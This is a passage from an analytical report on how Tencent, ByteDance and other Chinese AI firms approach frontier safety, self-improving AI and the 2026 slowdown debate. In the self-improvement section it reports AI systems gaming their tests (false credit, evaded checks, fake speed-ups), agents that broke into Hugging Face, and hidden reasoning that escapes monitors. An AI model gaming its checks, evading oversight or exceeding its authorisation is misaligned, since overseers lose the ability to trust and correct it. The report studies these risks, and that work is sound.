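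Tong was describing what Tencent sells and Yao what it should learn to build, so the two men can work together without settling the question. Ma's 2026 preface is consistent with both views, since he writes of approaching AGI but says Hunyuan's aim is a full range of models from large to small, instead of a single giant one. Yao's view has more consequences for safety. A company can check each specialised tool for the harm it might do in its own field, but a general model has abilities that nobody trained it for, so its developer has to look for them.

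### Which risks Yao named

Yao named no danger of AGI in the June talk. He said people in Silicon Valley were worrying that AI would take every job within a year or two, and some concluded that they should make money fast and retire. He set this fear aside, saying Tencent judged AI to be "a long-term game" that had barely begun. He did not say whether jobs would be safe over that longer period, and he described his own ambition as automating everything, first in the digital world and now in the physical one too.

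Yao mentioned safety once. He had been rereading the conclusion of his doctoral thesis, which listed four directions for future work: training models to act as agents, "safe and robust deployment", scientific discovery and helping people. He felt lucky to be working on exactly these now. So he regards safe deployment as part of his job, but he didn't say what the work involves or what it is meant to prevent.

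It would have been an obvious subject for Yao, who created ReAct, a method that lets a language model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Much of today's work on agents builds on that method. In June, five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, he said that coding agents were fundamental because a model that controls its own files and runs in a container (an isolated software environment) becomes a complete system.

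Yao's remarks on testing also bear on safety, although he didn't present them that way. He thinks Chinese developers put too much effort into leaderboards and should evaluate models on real use. Tencent releases preview versions partly to find flaws that leaderboards miss. This should make Hunyuan more useful and less prone to silly mistakes, but it is a poor way to find dangerous abilities, because ordinary users rarely ask for exploits and the people who do won't send Tencent feedback.

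Yao spoke by video link alongside researchers from several rival developers at the AGI-Next summit, which Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. In the excerpts in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he worried about whether China could make advanced chip-making machines and whether its businesses would pay for software. He also said Chinese researchers preferred "safer problems", meaning ones that others had already shown to be solvable, and he wanted more people willing to take very risky bets. These concerns are all about failing to make progress. ChinaTalk cut the discussion to about half its length, so its version is weak evidence that he raised no others.

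Yao's silence in June is better documented, but he was at a product event with a senior colleague as host, so it doesn't show what he thinks about the dangers of AI. He must know the arguments, because he spent time at OpenAI, where people often debate them.

### Do the principles bind the AGI work?

On paper, the principles apply to Hunyuan. Tencent says in the ESG report that they govern the development and deployment of AI "across our businesses and operations", which must include the model. By January 2026 Hunyuan was used for more than 900 purposes inside the company, up from over 600 in the 2023 ESG report. The board approved the report, and two of its committees reviewed it. In some clauses Tencent also makes factual claims, saying that it has a mechanism for responding to risk and that it sets red lines. If it had neither, it would have misinformed its shareholders as a listed company,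 which is more serious than falling short of an ideal.

The ESG report is less encouraging about who would enforce the principles. The ESG working group has five special committees, covering privacy and data security, biodiversity, staff diversity, communication and suppliers, but none for AI. In 2025 Tencent also created a group-wide committee for personal data protection. The chief strategy officer and the chief financial officer lead the working group, which meets the responsible board committee twice a year. Tencent does not appear to have said publicly whether anyone in the ESG structure could delay a Hunyuan release, or whether anyone had to approve the AGI goal.

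Tencent Cloud also obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which means an outside certifier has looked at how the cloud business handles AI risk. The standard covers an organisation's procedures and does not limit model capabilities.

If Yao's team found that its next model could break into well-defended computer systems, it would have to act, since Tencent promises to respond quickly when it finds a hazard. The principles would allow the team to cancel the model, retrain it on filtered data, offer it only as a closed service, or publish the weights with a warning. Each of these counts as handling the problem, and Tencent would judge whether it had done so "effectively". Yao, Lau and Ma would presumably make the choice, taking their competitors' release dates into account.

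## ByteDance: the Seed team's AGI aims

While Yao Shunyu wants Tencent to build an organisation for AGI, ByteDance already has an AGI research programme inside Seed, the unit that builds its models. Seed's website gives its mission as "Advancing the frontier of intelligence, in service of humanity". ByteDance has published a good deal about advancing AI, but until October 2026 it published very little about how advanced AI might fail to serve humanity.

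### A late start, 2023–2025

ByteDance set up Seed in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Liang Rubo, the chief executive, admitted in January 2024 that the company had reacted slowly. He told staff that its half-yearly technology reviews had not discussed GPT until 2023, although the better Chinese model startups were founded between 2018 and 2021.

ByteDance caught up in products first. Doubao came out in August 2023 and had 56 million monthly users by November 2024, half the total for all Chinese products of its kind, according to Lv's *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says*. An insider quoted in Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* praised Doubao's voice model but called its language model "merely average" and said it had not kept pace with DeepSeek.

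Liang responded at a staff meeting early in 2025. He discussed the opportunities ByteDance had missed in AI and set a goal of pushing the limits of intelligence, which he put ahead of product measures such as Doubao's daily users. This was a considerable change for a company that had grown rich by focusing on user numbers. It also left no obvious place for safety work, since making a model safer doesn't raise the limit of its intelligence and may lower its benchmark scores.

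In February Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Google's Gemini models, joined ByteDance from Google DeepMind to oversee basic research. TechNode compared his position to that of a chief scientist and said Zhu Wenjia still led Seed, but Pandaily soon reported that Wu was replacing Zhu. ByteDance responded that Wu would focus on research and Zhu on applications, with both reporting to Liang. Wu now runs the whole unit.

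ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had no executive post but took a close interest in its AI research. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research* describes him reading papers and, from late 2023, calling on the researchers who wrote important ones, some of them still doctoral students. Feng Jiashi, a former professor who had joined ByteDance, had been coaching him since 2023. According to people close to the company, Zhang encouraged its researchers to work on fundamental questions. This account is second-hand, but it fits what ByteDance did next.

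### How Seed Edge works

ByteDance launched Seed Edge on 23 January 2025 for AI research that is too slow or too uncertain to help with the next model. It began as a virtual team, whose members came together by project without forming a separate institute. ByteDance's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025) set out five research directions.

1. **Reasoning.** Seed wanted to use as much computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, as developers use for pre-training. It also wanted to let models think for longer when they answer a question.
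2. **Perception.** A single model would both understand and generate images, sound and text, and learn how the world works directly from raw data. Seed hoped this would free models from the limits of language.
3. **Model design.** Researchers would design models and the chips' software together, for the next generation of hardware.
4. **Learning methods.** They would look for something more efficient than predicting the next token, and than back-propagation, the procedure that traces an error back through a network to correct its parameters.
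5. **The next scaling direction.** Developers had improved models by enlarging pre-training and then by lengthening the thinking time. Seed wanted to find what to enlarge next.

Seed Edge also changed how researchers get chips and how managers judge their work. In most AI companies, an uncertain project competes for chips with the model that customers are waiting for, and usually loses. According to ByteDance's web page *Seed Edge*, the programme manages its own computing power and allots it by project. Its members also have a longer review cycle. In a November 2026 version of the page, ByteDance promises them no half-yearly reviews and no OKRs, the "objectives and key results" that many technology companies set for staff. A researcher can therefore spend two years on an idea that fails without getting a bad review every six months.

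None of the five directions was about safety. The closest was a plan, listed under learning methods, to use explainability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, to study how models acquire their abilities. This could help safety researchers, but Seed wanted it to improve training. The word "alignment" appears once, as part of a standard training recipe that Seed hoped to replace with something more efficient.

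By November 2026 the list was down to four. Seed had dropped learning methods and the next scaling direction, along with the explainability work, and had added agents that use tools and act on what they see and hear. Under reasoning it now listed memory, online learning (the model goes on learning while people use it), "intrinsic rewards" (rewards the model generates for itself, for example when it discovers something new) and proactiveness (acting without waiting for an instruction). All of these could make an assistant much more useful, but they also make it harder to test, like the self-learning models that Eddie Wu wants at Alibaba. An assistant that pursues its own rewards may also do things nobody asked for.

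The programme has produced a "looped" language model, which passes its working through the same layers repeatedly and so does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of written steps. Seed also published a paper on this kind of hidden reasoning in October 2026. Developers now catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and they can catch less this way as more of that reasoning moves out of the text.

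The other is EdgeBench, a July 2026 test of how well agents learn from real environments. Seed reported that their progress follows a "log-sigmoid" pattern. The natural reading is an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time, which can be written as

*s*(*t*) = *S* / (1 + (*t*₀/*t*)^*k*),

where *s* is the agent's score after time *t*, *S* the highest score it can reach, *t*₀ the time it needs to get halfway and *k* the steepness of the curve. Take *k* = 1 and *t*₀ = 10 hours, purely as an illustration. The agent reaches 9% of its ceiling after one hour, 50% after ten and 91% after a hundred. If dangerous skills develop in the same way, a one-hour safety test would miss most of what the agent could do with a week.

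ByteDance has not published a definition of the general intelligence that Seed Edge is pursuing. Lv's article describes AGI as AI that aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain, but that is the reporter's own explanation. In early 2025 the company described Seed Edge as exploring paths to general intelligence, and by August 2026 as "dedicated to establishing general intelligence". The programme's ambition may have grown, or the wording may differ only because of translation.

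### What Liang, Zhang, Wu and the team have said about risk

The mission, Seed Edge, language-model and careers pages of the Seed website contain no remark by Liang, Zhang or Wu on the dangers of AI. Nor do press accounts of Seed Edge and Wu's appointment in 2025, Fortune's long article on ByteDance that December, or reports of Seed's new safety department in October 2026. These sources are too few to establish that the three have been silent. They speak mostly to their own staff, and a warning in an internal talk or a Chinese interview could easily have gone unnoticed abroad.

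Zhang's best-known statement on responsibility predates Seed and concerns content. In April 2018 regulators shut Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance app for jokes and short videos, for vulgarity. In a published apology, translated by the China Media Project, Zhang wrote that the company had put too much faith in technology and had not understood that socialist core values must guide it. He promised to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Most statements on AI safety don't include a specific number like this. But Zhang was responding to the shutdown, so the apology shows how ByteDance reacts to an order rather than what he worries about.

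His more recent reported remark, that staff should not expect parity with the top American labs before 2029 or 2030, was about capability.

In April 2025 the Seed team described itself on GitHub, the code-sharing site, as seeking new approaches to general intelligence and "pursuing the upper limit of intelligence" (in translation), according to a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms. It said it hoped to contribute to technological and social progress. The wording on ByteDance's site was almost the same in October 2026, when 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* repeated it.

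The language-model group goes further. Its *LLM* page on Seed's research site says it wants long-reasoning models to solve problems that people cannot yet solve. The group also wants to build a "Super Intelligence System" to speed up science, the economy and daily life. ByteDance lists these aims among its research topics, whereas Eddie Wu's speech on ASI made headlines for similar ambitions. The group does not explain how people would check the answers to problems they cannot solve.

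Seed said more about its aims on 14 October 2026, in a post advertising jobs in its new safety department. It said the point of AGI is to make advanced intelligence serve people over the long term, as well as to reach a higher level of intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026). Seed called safety and alignment a core capability that would determine whether models could be used on a large scale.

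This commercial reason for safety is useful because a company will keep paying for something that helps it sell, and businesses will not give an agent their files if it might delete them. But it only covers failures that put customers off. A model that follows instructions perfectly could be very popular and still help one customer in a million to make a nerve agent. Seed will need a motive other than adoption to address that risk.

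### Seedance 2.0 and the complaints of February 2026

In February 2026, ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.0, a model that makes short videos from text, pictures, clips and sound. Pan Tianhong, who runs a popular film-making channel in China, complained almost at once. He had uploaded a photograph of his face and got back a video in which he spoke in a voice very like his own, though he had supplied no recording. ByteDance suspended the function within days and stopped users from supplying pictures of real people as references.

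An Irish director posted a Seedance clip, made from a two-line prompt, of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop, and other users made videos with famous film characters. The Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission on a massive scale. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that ByteDance had stocked Seedance with a pirated library of Disney characters. Paramount also sent one, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA protested the use of its members' faces and voices.

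On 16 February ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use of protected works and people's likenesses, but did not say how. It reportedly postponed the worldwide launch in March. Later that month it brought Seedance to its video editor CapCut in a handful of countries. It limited the use of real faces and protected characters and added an invisible watermark to the output.

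This dispute was about content and legal rights, so it is no evidence of how ByteDance would handle risks from weapons or from losing control of an AI system. The victims could recognise themselves, and the studios among them had lawyers. Outsiders prompted both changes, a blogger in the first case and mainly the studios in the second. ByteDance may have been planning safeguards anyway, but it could have foreseen that people would use a video generator to make videos of film stars fighting, and it launched without effective safeguards against this.

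The limits probably work better for faces than for characters. Software can detect a face in an uploaded photograph quite reliably, but a user can describe Spider-Man without naming him or uploading anything, so ByteDance also has to examine the finished video. Filtering doesn't address Disney's allegation about the training data.

Pan's case is slightly relevant to frontier risk. ByteDance seems not to have intended the model to guess a man's voice from his face. The model may have learned the connection from his many public videos. If so, a user discovered an unplanned ability after release, whereas a developer would much rather find out before release that a model can write exploits. ByteDance could at least switch the function off, because Seedance is a closed model.

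ByteDance continued to improve the function that had caused the trouble. It lists Seedance 2.5 as released on 31 July 2026 and promotes the model's 30-second stories and better use of reference material.

### Who works on safety at Seed

Seed had some safety staff well before October 2026. On its website in December 2024, ByteDance described one researcher in the language-model team as working on "super alignment", which usually means keeping an AI to human intentions when it is more capable than its supervisors. She also developed AGIEval, a set of test questions that other companies use. Responsible AI was one of eight teams on the website, alongside others such as speech and robotics.

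ByteDance's job advertisements give a rough idea of its safety work. The Responsible AI team advertised for a *Research Scientist* to make foundation models and agents more reliable, safe and trustworthy. Other posts were in the data team. According to copies on the job site Outscal, a *Model Safety Analyst* would find new ways to test models in extreme situations, and a *Model Red-teaming Analyst* would attack models to find their weaknesses, with help from academics and outside testers. The excerpts of these two descriptions do not mention weapons or loss of control. It is unclear how many of these posts ByteDance filled.

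Yan Lin leads the new department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, and reports to Wu Yonghui. The department combines the Responsible AI team with part of the team behind Seed's chat models, according to an internal email described in Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Its two stated priorities are making agents safer and guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from advanced models. Seed had not previously published anything this specific about frontier risk.

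According to 凤凰网, its work starts with written rules for model behaviour and a system for evaluating safety. The researchers will then look for better safety training at each stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and have models attack one another automatically to find weaknesses faster than people could. For risks nobody has foreseen, they are to develop training that carries over to new situations, and ways to monitor a model, block its actions and trace the cause. Blocking matters most for agents, because a model that has learned to refuse bad requests may still do harm while carrying out a good one, and something outside the model then has to stop it.

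AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) adds that Seed promised the department computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and said it would seek independent testing. The ten new researchers will join existing staff and work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. Seed was hiring for far more posts elsewhere, with nearly 100 advertised in the United States alone in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026).

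Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays The Paper's claim that no other frontier AI lab in China has a department of this kind. At other Chinese labs, safety work has mostly been part of company-wide compliance. The move into Seed lets safety researchers change how a model is trained instead of checking it at the end. The drawback is that Yan reports to the man whose job is to make Seed's models more capable, whereas compliance officers have a different boss from the people who want to release the model. No published account mentions a power to delay a release or a result that would trigger a delay. If the department found that a new model gave real help with a pathogen, Wu would presumably decide what to do about it, perhaps with Liang.

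ByteDance keeps more control over its strongest models than Alibaba or Tencent do over their open ones. It sells access to them through its cloud service, Volcano Engine, and does not seem to have published the weights of Seed2.0. It has released the weights of smaller models, including Seed-OSS-36B under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. The index found no training code and no information on where the data came from. NVIDIA's *bytedance / seed-oss-36b-instruct* lists the model's safety measures as filtered training data, safety fine-tuning and regular evaluation. Only the filtering would be hard for a user to undo, and the protection it gives depends on what ByteDance removed.

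### Political caution or low priority?

ByteDance's leaders may avoid the subject because of the company's position abroad. American officials have claimed for years that Beijing could obtain TikTok users' data or influence what they see. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale, and Gordon (2025), in *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*, described the deal meant to settle the matter. ByteDance declined to comment for his article. If an executive said that Doubao might one day help somebody attack a power grid, the company's opponents in Washington could quote the remark against it. ByteDance is also private, so no analyst can question Liang on an earnings call.

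This explains why Liang, Zhang and Wu say little about anything, but it explains Seed's choice of subjects less well. A team that feared alarming American politicians would hardly have advertised a "Super Intelligence System", and an account of its safety tests would have reassured them more than it provoked them. Political pressure had not ended by October 2026, yet Seed announced its safety department and offered jobs for it in California.

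Alternatively, frontier risk may have had little place in ByteDance's planning. Liang's 2025 goal left it out, and so did all five directions of Seed Edge, although that programme was meant for long-term, uncertain research. Zhang's estimate of American parity suggests a reason, since a company that expects to trail until 2029 or 2030 may assume that others will meet the dangers first and that it can learn from them. That would be a natural assumption for a company trying to catch up, but it is risky because a model well behind the best can still be good at finding security holes in software.

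The opposing evidence is the super-alignment researcher of 2024 and the Responsible AI team. ByteDance may also have had a large safety programme that it kept secret. But if Seed had one for weapons and agents, it is a little odd that it had to assemble a department from the Responsible AI and chat teams and then search worldwide for ten people to work on the hardest problems.

Low priority therefore better explains the team's record up to the autumn of 2026, though political caution probably accounts for much of its leaders' reticence. The team's approach then changed. The announcement came three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the new department's concern with keeping agents within their authorisation suggests that Seed had taken notice of the incident. By November ByteDance was recruiting on its careers page for "advancing model capabilities and safety in tandem".

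## Self-improving AI and the 2026 calls to slow down

The heads of the four companies have publicly raised concerns about leaked data, lost jobs and unprofitable data centres, so their positions are hard to compare. But all four face the question of whether to build AI that improves itself, and how fast, which became a practical question in 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" on schedule, and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*.

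### How the loop works

An AI system proposes a change to itself or to a related system and runs an experiment to test it. If the test score goes up, the system keeps the change, and the next round starts from the improved version. The change can be to the training data, the model's weights, the code of an agent built around the model, the training infrastructure, or the research process as a whole.

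Self-improvement is recursive only if each round makes the system better at carrying out the next one. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools meets this condition if the new tools help it rewrite itself more effectively, but not if they only help it fix more bugs.

The difference can be stated as a test. Let *A*ₙ be the system after *n* rounds, and let *g*(*A*) be the gain that system *A* achieves when it improves some fixed program on a fixed budget. Self-improvement means that *A*ₙ does better than *A*ₙ₋₁ on ordinary tasks. Recursive self-improvement also requires

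*g*(*A*ₙ) > *g*(*A*ₙ₋₁).

According to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？*, an introduction to the subject by 赵志民 (2026), no developer had publicly passed this test by late September 2026. The best evidence came from AIDE², a system that the startup Weco presented in July. One agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code without supervision and produced seven successively better versions, which also did better on unseen tasks. The result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. But Weco did not show that the improved agent was better at improving other agents.

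*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can form the self-improvement loop together, without a single program that rewrites itself. It also notes that people's share of the work can shrink gradually. A company may therefore be some way into the process without having decided to start.

How much the loop speeds things up depends on its strength. Suppose each unit of progress in one round adds *r* units to the next. If *r* is below 1, an initial gain of one unit eventually grows to

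1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*),

and then stops. If *r* reaches 1, the gains sustain themselves, and above 1 they explode. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model that puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11% to 25% to progress that came from elsewhere. Naam conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

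### Why self-improvement makes AI harder to control

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program called a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Hardly any real program could meet that condition, so today's developers make the change and then test it. This works only if the test is reliable, and AI systems have often found ways to cheat. EURISKO, a program from 1981, learned to record false credit for discoveries. A more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, got around a check meant to catch made-up output. AIDE² produced fake speed-ups, and hidden tests reduced its cheating but did not end it.

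Cheating is a more serious problem in a self-improving system than in an ordinary product, because the system keeps whatever scores well and so may keep and build on the cheating. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that successor systems can inherit such deviations, and that changes to how a system selects its experience or rewards itself can reinforce them.

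*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates three cases that help show how serious an error is. In the first, a system corrects its work within one task and then forgets the correction, so a bad correction disappears. In the second, it carries a change into later tasks, and an error lasts until somebody finds it. In the third, it changes the procedure that decides which future changes to accept. An error there is the worst because it can weaken the check that should catch it.

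People also have less time to notice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, treats sustained progress from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024 as a warning sign. If a generation used to take ten months, it would take two, and a three-month safety review would end after the next model was finished. The developer could wait for the review but would lose most of the speed it had gained.

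None of this requires an explosion, since a loop with an *r* of 0.1 can still pass on a flaw. Naam's estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within months of the first self-improving system, but a much weaker reason to stop worrying about control. The usual remedy is to keep a system's tests, and the permissions that define what it may change, out of its reach. 赵志民 recommends doing this and leaving the final veto with people.

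### "The Last AI Built by Humans"

On 10 September 2026, thirty-five researchers posted the paper "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement", and revised it five days later. Some work at ByteDance, others at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The paper divides self-improvement into five levels by how many of the decisions the AI makes (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026).

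1. The AI carries out upgrades that people have designed.
2. It diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It chooses what to learn next, including which new information or experience it needs.
4. It goes on adapting after its developer has released it.
5. It redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The third stage of Eddie Wu's roadmap at Alibaba would combine Levels 4 and 5. Of 491 existing papers classified by level, 75.4% (about 370) fell in the first two levels and only 5.9% (29) reached Level 5. Even these 29 don't amount to a working example of self-improving AI, because the level is based on what the researchers let the AI change and gives little indication of how well the result held up. Sustaining gains over several generations of models remains an open problem.

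The paper predicts that software engineering will advance fastest because programs can be tested immediately, while robots and new medicines take longer and cost more to test. It aims to cut the labour and computing that new models require, and argues that automating AI research could give a developer a competitive advantage. It also says the project could fail by its own standards if building and testing each successor costs more than the successor is worth.

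The five-stage plan's main safeguard is testing in verified environments, so that a developer knows an update is safe and useful before using it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Even at Level 5, people can set the objectives, protect the tests from interference, grant access to resources and veto a release. The plan has no timetable.

Engineers can use a veto well only if they have enough information about the change they are judging. At Level 1 they designed the upgrade and know what to look for. At Level 5 the AI would have devised both the change and the method used to make it, and the engineers might have only test scores to go on. The paper's requirement for protected tests is therefore essential. Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the paper describes a gradual handover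 of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. There may therefore be no obvious moment to use the veto.

Blomquist didn't consider the paper a practical road map, and it had not been peer-reviewed. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He argued that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. His objection holds against full independence from people, but it is weaker against Levels 2 and 3, where people supply the hardware and the AI only decides what to do with it.

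The five levels are a poor measure of danger by themselves. They describe who makes the decisions, whereas the American developers' thresholds are based on how much research AI takes over and how fast progress becomes. OpenAI says it would halt development at its highest threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind asks whether AI could fully automate a team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost. A Level 5 system that improves by 1% a year might be less dangerous than a Level 1 system that produces a new model every week.

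The paper is not ByteDance policy just because ByteDance employees co-wrote it. Companies often let researchers publish with university colleagues, and the published accounts contain no endorsement by Liang Rubo or Wu Yonghui. The paper does show that people at the company study self-improvement seriously. Seed's website is better evidence of what the company wants. It lists online learning, which is close to Level 4, among the aims of Seed Edge.

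Qu Ao, a former member of Seed, takes the prospect less seriously. He told 凤凰网 in *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026) that self-improvement was still a gimmick and that only partial loops were running. But he thought an important change came in 2026, when agents became good enough at coding and keeping track of long tasks to read a program, change it, run it, study the result and start again without human help.

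### Amodei's call and Beijing's answer

Anthropic had already asked in June for "the option" of a temporary worldwide pause, because it feared losing control of AI systems that could improve themselves. Chow (2026) noted in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that critics called such warnings marketing hype. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace at the frontier, again citing self-improvement. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and called for the United States to keep its chip export controls and take other measures to slow China down.

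Chinese state media responded mainly to the second part. On 14 September an editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the appeal by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The same day Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and listed its threats, beginning with those to Communist Party rule.

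Also on 14 September, China published the 2026 version of the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework. It said AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction might go beyond what they can foresee and control. It also mentioned AI's growing ability to deceive. Amodei had said much the same two days earlier.

The two responses are compatible because a government can think that self-improving AI is dangerous and still object to a remedy that would keep it in second place. Amodei made it easy for Beijing to reject the slowdown by tying it to export controls, and his critics could point to Anthropic's preparations for a stock-market listing as a motive. The China Daily editorial itself ended by calling for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone.

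A Chinese executive who publicly supported Amodei after 14 September would have been contradicting the Foreign Ministry. The new framework offered a safer way to raise the same concern, because an executive could quote the regulator's words about self-improvement without mentioning Anthropic.

### What the four companies have said

Alibaba has taken the clearest position on whether to build self-improving AI. At the September Apsara conference, Eddie Wu called it the route to ASI. He doesn't appear to have responded directly to the proposed slowdown, but the only limit he named on Alibaba's growth was a shortage of data-centre supplies, which suggests he doesn't favour slowing down.

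It is less clear that Alibaba has achieved what Wu described. The 33 cycles it reported produced a better model, but to show recursion it would have to show that the model also got better at running the cycles. For example, it could have the first and last versions each improve the same outside model with the same computing power. Its experiment with adapting software to a new chip comes closer, because a model that makes chips more productive leaves more computing power for training the next model.

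Tencent's position is harder to establish. Its Hunyuan unit has released Hyra-1.0, a research agent for recursive self-improvement in science and engineering that is meant to learn during real AI research work, according to 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short notice on an obscure site. If the notice is accurate, Tencent has begun building the kind of system that Amodei wanted to slow down, without the speeches about superintelligence that accompanied Alibaba's experiments.

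Yao Shunyu has been quoted as calling self-improvement "a very plain idea", but the remark does not appear in the transcript of his talk with Dowson Tong on 5 June 2026, and its date and context are unclear. "Plain" might mean obvious, easy or unexciting, which would have very different implications for safety, so the remark is not enough to establish Tencent's position.

The June Sinica Podcast transcript helps a little. Tong said AI was now generating the vast majority of code, while engineers designed the systems and stepped in periodically to correct it. Yao said there was no secret to building a large model. Developers had to get the infrastructure and data right, and the algorithms were relatively simple. He thought the harder decisions, such as whom to hire, when to release a model and which trade-offs to accept, depended on taste rather than a formula. If he is right, agents could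 take over much of the work on a new model quite soon while people still decided what the model was for, though Yao did not draw that conclusion himself. He also called AI "a long-term game", but he was talking about competition and jobs, three months before Amodei's essay.

Robin Li's "self-evolution" at Baidu is a more limited idea. By his account, the agents learn as they work but don't redesign the models they run on or the procedure for training the next ERNIE. Baidu has not published a plan for recursive self-improvement comparable to Alibaba's. At the APEC summit in November, Li said that risk was no reason not to go forward, which is hard to reconcile with support for a slowdown.

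ByteDance does not seem to have replied to Amodei either. Its clearest action came a month later, when Seed created its safety department. The company put more people on safety while continuing to work on models that learn as they go. Amodei might well approve of the added safety staff, but he had also asked for a slower pace.

Press accounts of the September debate focus on officials and American executives, so they could easily have missed a remark by one of the four companies in a Chinese interview or a staff meeting.

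### Does trailing the leaders make the danger distant?

The Wall Street Journal reported in September, in an article carried by Mint (2026), that the end of the world feels like a "first-world problem" to some engineers at China's top AI labs. The engineers said they still trailed American labs by months or more, and some thought the technology was too young to pose anything but a distant threat to humanity. The article doesn't name them or their employers, so it is evidence of a mood in the industry that can't be attributed to any of the four companies. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gave the reasonable explanation that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because progress is faster there.

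The engineers argue that the danger is far off for everybody, which Naam's estimate lends some support, and that it is far off for them because they are behind. The second argument depends on the size of the gap. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the South China Morning Post, in an article CNA republished, that American companies appeared several months ahead. If the gap is six months, a dangerous system that American labs will build in a year is about eighteen months away for Chinese labs. The extra six months would be useful, but the danger would still not be far off.

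If the American labs took Amodei's advice and moved at half speed while the Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-month gap would close in a year, and the Chinese labs would then meet the new dangers first. The engineers' comfort therefore depends partly on American labs ignoring the call to slow down. Amodei wants tighter controls on China because of the same arithmetic, which may be why Beijing found the two halves of his proposal impossible to separate.

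A Chinese developer claims to have already caught up in at least one field. After Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August the startup Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said it had. If the company's claim is even roughly right, a dangerous capability spread from the US to China within months.

Knowledge spreads faster than computing power. Yao came to Tencent from OpenAI and Wu Yonghui to ByteDance from Google, and anyone can read the five-level paper. The best counterargument is Grunewald's point about chips. American companies have more computing power, and a self-improving system needs a lot of it to run experiments, so a Chinese lab that knows the method may still be unable to use it at full scale. But Chinese researchers, as he also said, are very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, and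 self-improving systems are good at writing more efficient software. Alibaba's chip experiment was a small example of this.

This creates a problem for any trailing company that hopes to catch up through self-improvement. If self-improvement works, the gap shrinks, and the company can no longer treat being behind as a reason not to worry. If it doesn't work, the company has less to fear but also less reason to invest in it. The startups Zhipu and MiniMax are also pursuing self-training systems, so the four incumbents can't assume that their domestic rivals will wait.

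Being behind in AI also does not protect a company from a system that someone else loses control of. Hugging Face had not built the agents that broke into it in July 2026. The same could happen to a Chinese cloud company, regardless of how advanced its own models are.

Being behind does have an advantage, because followers can learn from the leaders' accidents. A Chinese lab can read about the tests that AI systems have cheated on and hide its own tests accordingly, before it has a model good enough to cheat in the same way. This requires the leaders to publish their failures and the followers to act on them in time. ByteDance set up its safety department three months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick for a large company but about half as long as the lead the Americans are supposed to have.

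## What the four companies have signed, published and been tested on

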